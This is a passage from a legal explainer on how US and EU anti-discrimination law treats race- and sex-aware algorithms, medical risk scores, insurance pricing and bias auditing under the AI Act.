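The Court left room for remedies to specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. The national correction of kidney waiting times partly resembles such a remedy, because it helps only people whom a race adjustment delayed. But no court has ruled that the old kidney equation was illegal.

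Courts have not settled how the ruling applies to medical predictions. Strict scrutiny is not limited to decisions about scarce goods, so it could apply to a race term in a risk estimate, even though the term may take nothing from other patients, whereas admitting one university applicant leaves fewer places for others. In late 2021, New York told doctors to count being non-white or Hispanic as a risk factor when they allocated scarce COVID-19 drugs. Courts dismissed challenges to the policy without deciding whether it was lawful, because the plaintiffs could not show that it had harmed them.

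The table applies the statute and the three rulings to each way of using a label.

| Law or ruling | Group-specific threshold | Label inside the score | Label only in training or auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Rights Act of 1991, on job tests | Illegal | Illegal if it alters test scores | Not mentioned |
| *Ricci*, on employers | Illegal without strong evidence of liability, and the 1991 Act still applies | Same as for thresholds | Lawful in designing a test, riskier once results are known |
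| *Loomis*, on sentencing in Wisconsin | Undecided | Lawful for sex if it improves accuracy; race not considered | Not challenged |
| Harvard ruling, on race in public and federally funded bodies | Almost always illegal | Almost always illegal in admissions, unsettled in medicine | Undecided |

### Is race-aware design lawful?

Legal scholars disagree most about the last column. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues warn that *Ricci* may prevent an organisation from correcting a model after an audit reveals a racial gap, and they recommend building fairness in from the start. Pauline Kim replies in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that the city's mistake was to take a result away from identifiable people who had relied on it. On this reading, an employer can audit a model and use a better one for future applicants, who have no claim to the old one.

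Kim goes further in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), arguing that many uses of race in design are not discrimination and need no special justification. For example, a developer might use racial labels to find records that understate Black workers' performance, or to choose between two equally accurate models. Neither step holds anyone to a different standard because of their race. Deborah Hellman makes the bolder claim in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that the law may also permit an algorithm to use race when this makes its predictions more accurate. Her argument would cover a cancer model that gives family history less weight for Black patients because their records are less reliable.

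Ho and Xiang (2020) are more doubtful in *Affirmative Algorithms*. They expect courts to treat many fairness methods as affirmative action, and argue that numerical adjustments for race are incompatible with the Supreme Court's rulings on admissions. They see a better basis in government contracting cases, which let a public body use racial remedies for discrimination it took part in. The adjustment would have to match the body's share of responsibility for the present gap. The invented lender could not justify a lower threshold for group B just by showing that society had treated B unfairly.

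All these works predate the Harvard ruling. That ruling makes Hellman's position harder to defend for race but leaves Kim's largely intact. A dispute over a selective public school in Virginia offers Kim some support. In 2020 the school dropped its entrance exam and reserved places for the top students at each local middle school, partly to increase diversity. The staff who chose the students did not know their race. Asian American students' share of offers fell from 73% to 54%, but a federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case.

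The Justice Department takes a stricter view. In its July 2025 guidance for organisations that receive federal money, it says that choosing neutral criteria as stand-ins for race or sex can be illegal. An attribute-blind model that favours applicants from certain postcodes would be at legal risk if its developers chose those postcodes for their racial make-up. Measuring a model's error rates by race carries much less legal risk, because the measurement doesn't change anyone's result.

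### The rule on patient care tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health programmes. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a rule about "patient care decision support tools", which range from paper flowcharts to AI systems. Under the rule, as published in the eCFR (the online federal regulations), hospitals and other covered organisations must not discriminate through such tools. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those.

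The rule does not ban race-adjusted scores. *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies*, a January 2025 letter from HHS, uses the old kidney equation as an example. A hospital could switch to the race-free equation, or keep the old one and make reasonable efforts to ensure that patients recorded as Black did not lose referrals or transplant places they would otherwise qualify for. Switching is much simpler, because the race multiplier affects those same decisions.

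The letter suggests testing whether a tool's output changes when the recorded characteristic changes. It says a large hospital should do more than a small clinic, and that the use of race deserves more suspicion than the use of age, because age is more likely to have a clinical purpose. The general ban took effect in July 2024, and the duties to find and reduce risks followed in May 2025. The American College of Radiology reported that HHS had by then removed several online compliance resources and begun a major reorganisation, which made its enforcement plans less clear.

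The rule on tools was still in force in late 2026. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health* (2026) explains that in October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down only the parts of the wider regulation that treated gender-identity discrimination as sex discrimination. A woman can still complain that a tool discriminates by sex, but HHS can no longer use those parts to help a transgender patient who objects to how a hospital chose the sex label for a kidney score.

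### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Department of Justice (2025) changed its Title VI regulations that December. The Department of Commerce (2026) followed in April, also removing its provisions on affirmative action, and the U.S. Department of Education (2026) and HHS did the same in July.

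HHS argued that the old rules went beyond the statute and encouraged organisations to base decisions on race to avoid investigation. It will still consider statistical gaps, alongside other evidence, when it investigates intentional discrimination. Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI of the 1964 Civil Rights* calls the Justice Department's legal reasoning "a gross misrepresentation of the law" and predicts that the effects on health policy will take years to emerge.

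LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that HHS also deleted a provision that had let organisations give special consideration to race to reach groups they were not serving adequately. A hospital that lowered a screening threshold for such a group could have cited that provision. The Supreme Court had already ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that individuals cannot bring disparate impact claims under Title VI themselves. The HHS change does not affect other statutes, so workers can still sue employers under the 1991 Act.

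These changes matter more for race-free scores than for race-adjusted ones. A score with a race term explicitly treats patients differently by race, so a complaint about it does not need to rely on disparate impact. The 2021 kidney equation does not use race, but it tends to underestimate Black patients' kidney function and overestimate other people's. A complaint about those errors would normally be a disparate impact claim, which HHS no longer accepts under Title VI. It is less certain whether Section 1557 still supports such a claim, because that law borrows its enforcement mechanisms from Title VI and other statutes.

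### Sex, insurance and thresholds in the European Union

The European Union has rejected some statistically accurate uses of group labels that American law often allows. A 2004 directive required equal insurance premiums for men and women but let countries permit differences based on reliable statistics. The EU's Court of Justice struck down this exception in the 2011 *Test-Achats* case because it had no end date and so could defeat the aim of equal treatment. Insurers had to charge men and women equal premiums in new contracts from 21 December 2012.

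Suppose young men cost a car insurer €500 a year on average and young women €300, and the insurer has equal numbers of each. If it can't use the sex label, it must charge everyone €400 to break even, so the average woman pays €100 more than she costs. Juliane Kokott, the court's adviser in the case, accepted that sex can be statistically linked to risk. But she compared pricing by sex to pricing health insurance by skin colour on the grounds that skin cancer risk varies with it.

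Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2011, insurers can still collect data on their customers' sex after the ruling and use it to calculate reserves, as long as it does not change an individual's premium. They can also use factors correlated with sex, such as a car's engine size, if these affect risk in their own right.

The US Supreme Court had reached a similar result for workplace pensions in 1978, when it ruled that Los Angeles could not make female employees contribute 14.84% more because women live longer. That ruling does not cover insurance people buy for themselves, and many states let insurers consider sex.

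In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the European Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that let a university appoint a woman over a better-qualified man. But in *Kalliri* (2017), it also objected to a single threshold for everyone, a Greek requirement that police recruits be at least 1.70 metres tall, which excluded far more women than men. The court doubted that police work required this height and noted that other Greek forces had a lower minimum for women. Under EU law, a shared threshold like this can be illegal if it measures something that is a poor guide to the job.

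### Sensitive data and the AI Act

The General Data Protection Regulation also restricts which labels European organisations can hold. Its "special categories" of data include ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, which organisations can hold only under exceptions such as explicit consent. Sex and age are not on the list, so a bank can usually check its loans for a gap between men and women more easily than for one between ethnic groups.

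The AI Act of 2024 created an exception that lets developers of high-risk systems, such as those that score borrowers or job applicants, use sensitive data when they need it to find and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the exception to organisations that use high-risk systems, such as a bank that buys its credit scores, and to developers and users of other AI systems. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and also delayed the main rules for high-risk systems.

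The exception remains narrow. The EU's data protection authorities advised in January 2026 that such processing should stay "strictly necessary", according to the National Law Review, and the final law uses that standard. The new Article 4a of the EU AI Act, *Processing of special categories of personal data for bias detection and correction*, allows the processing only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The organisation must secure the data, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It may not let other parties see them, so an audit by a trusted outsider who holds the labels would probably need another legal basis, such as consent.

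Article 4a is therefore well suited to labels used in training or auditing. It is a poor basis for group-specific thresholds, because a bank would need every new applicant's ethnic origin for as long as it used them. Permission to process the data would also not make the thresholds lawful, since a separate EU directive forbids treating people less favourably because of their racial or ethnic origin, with only narrow exceptions.
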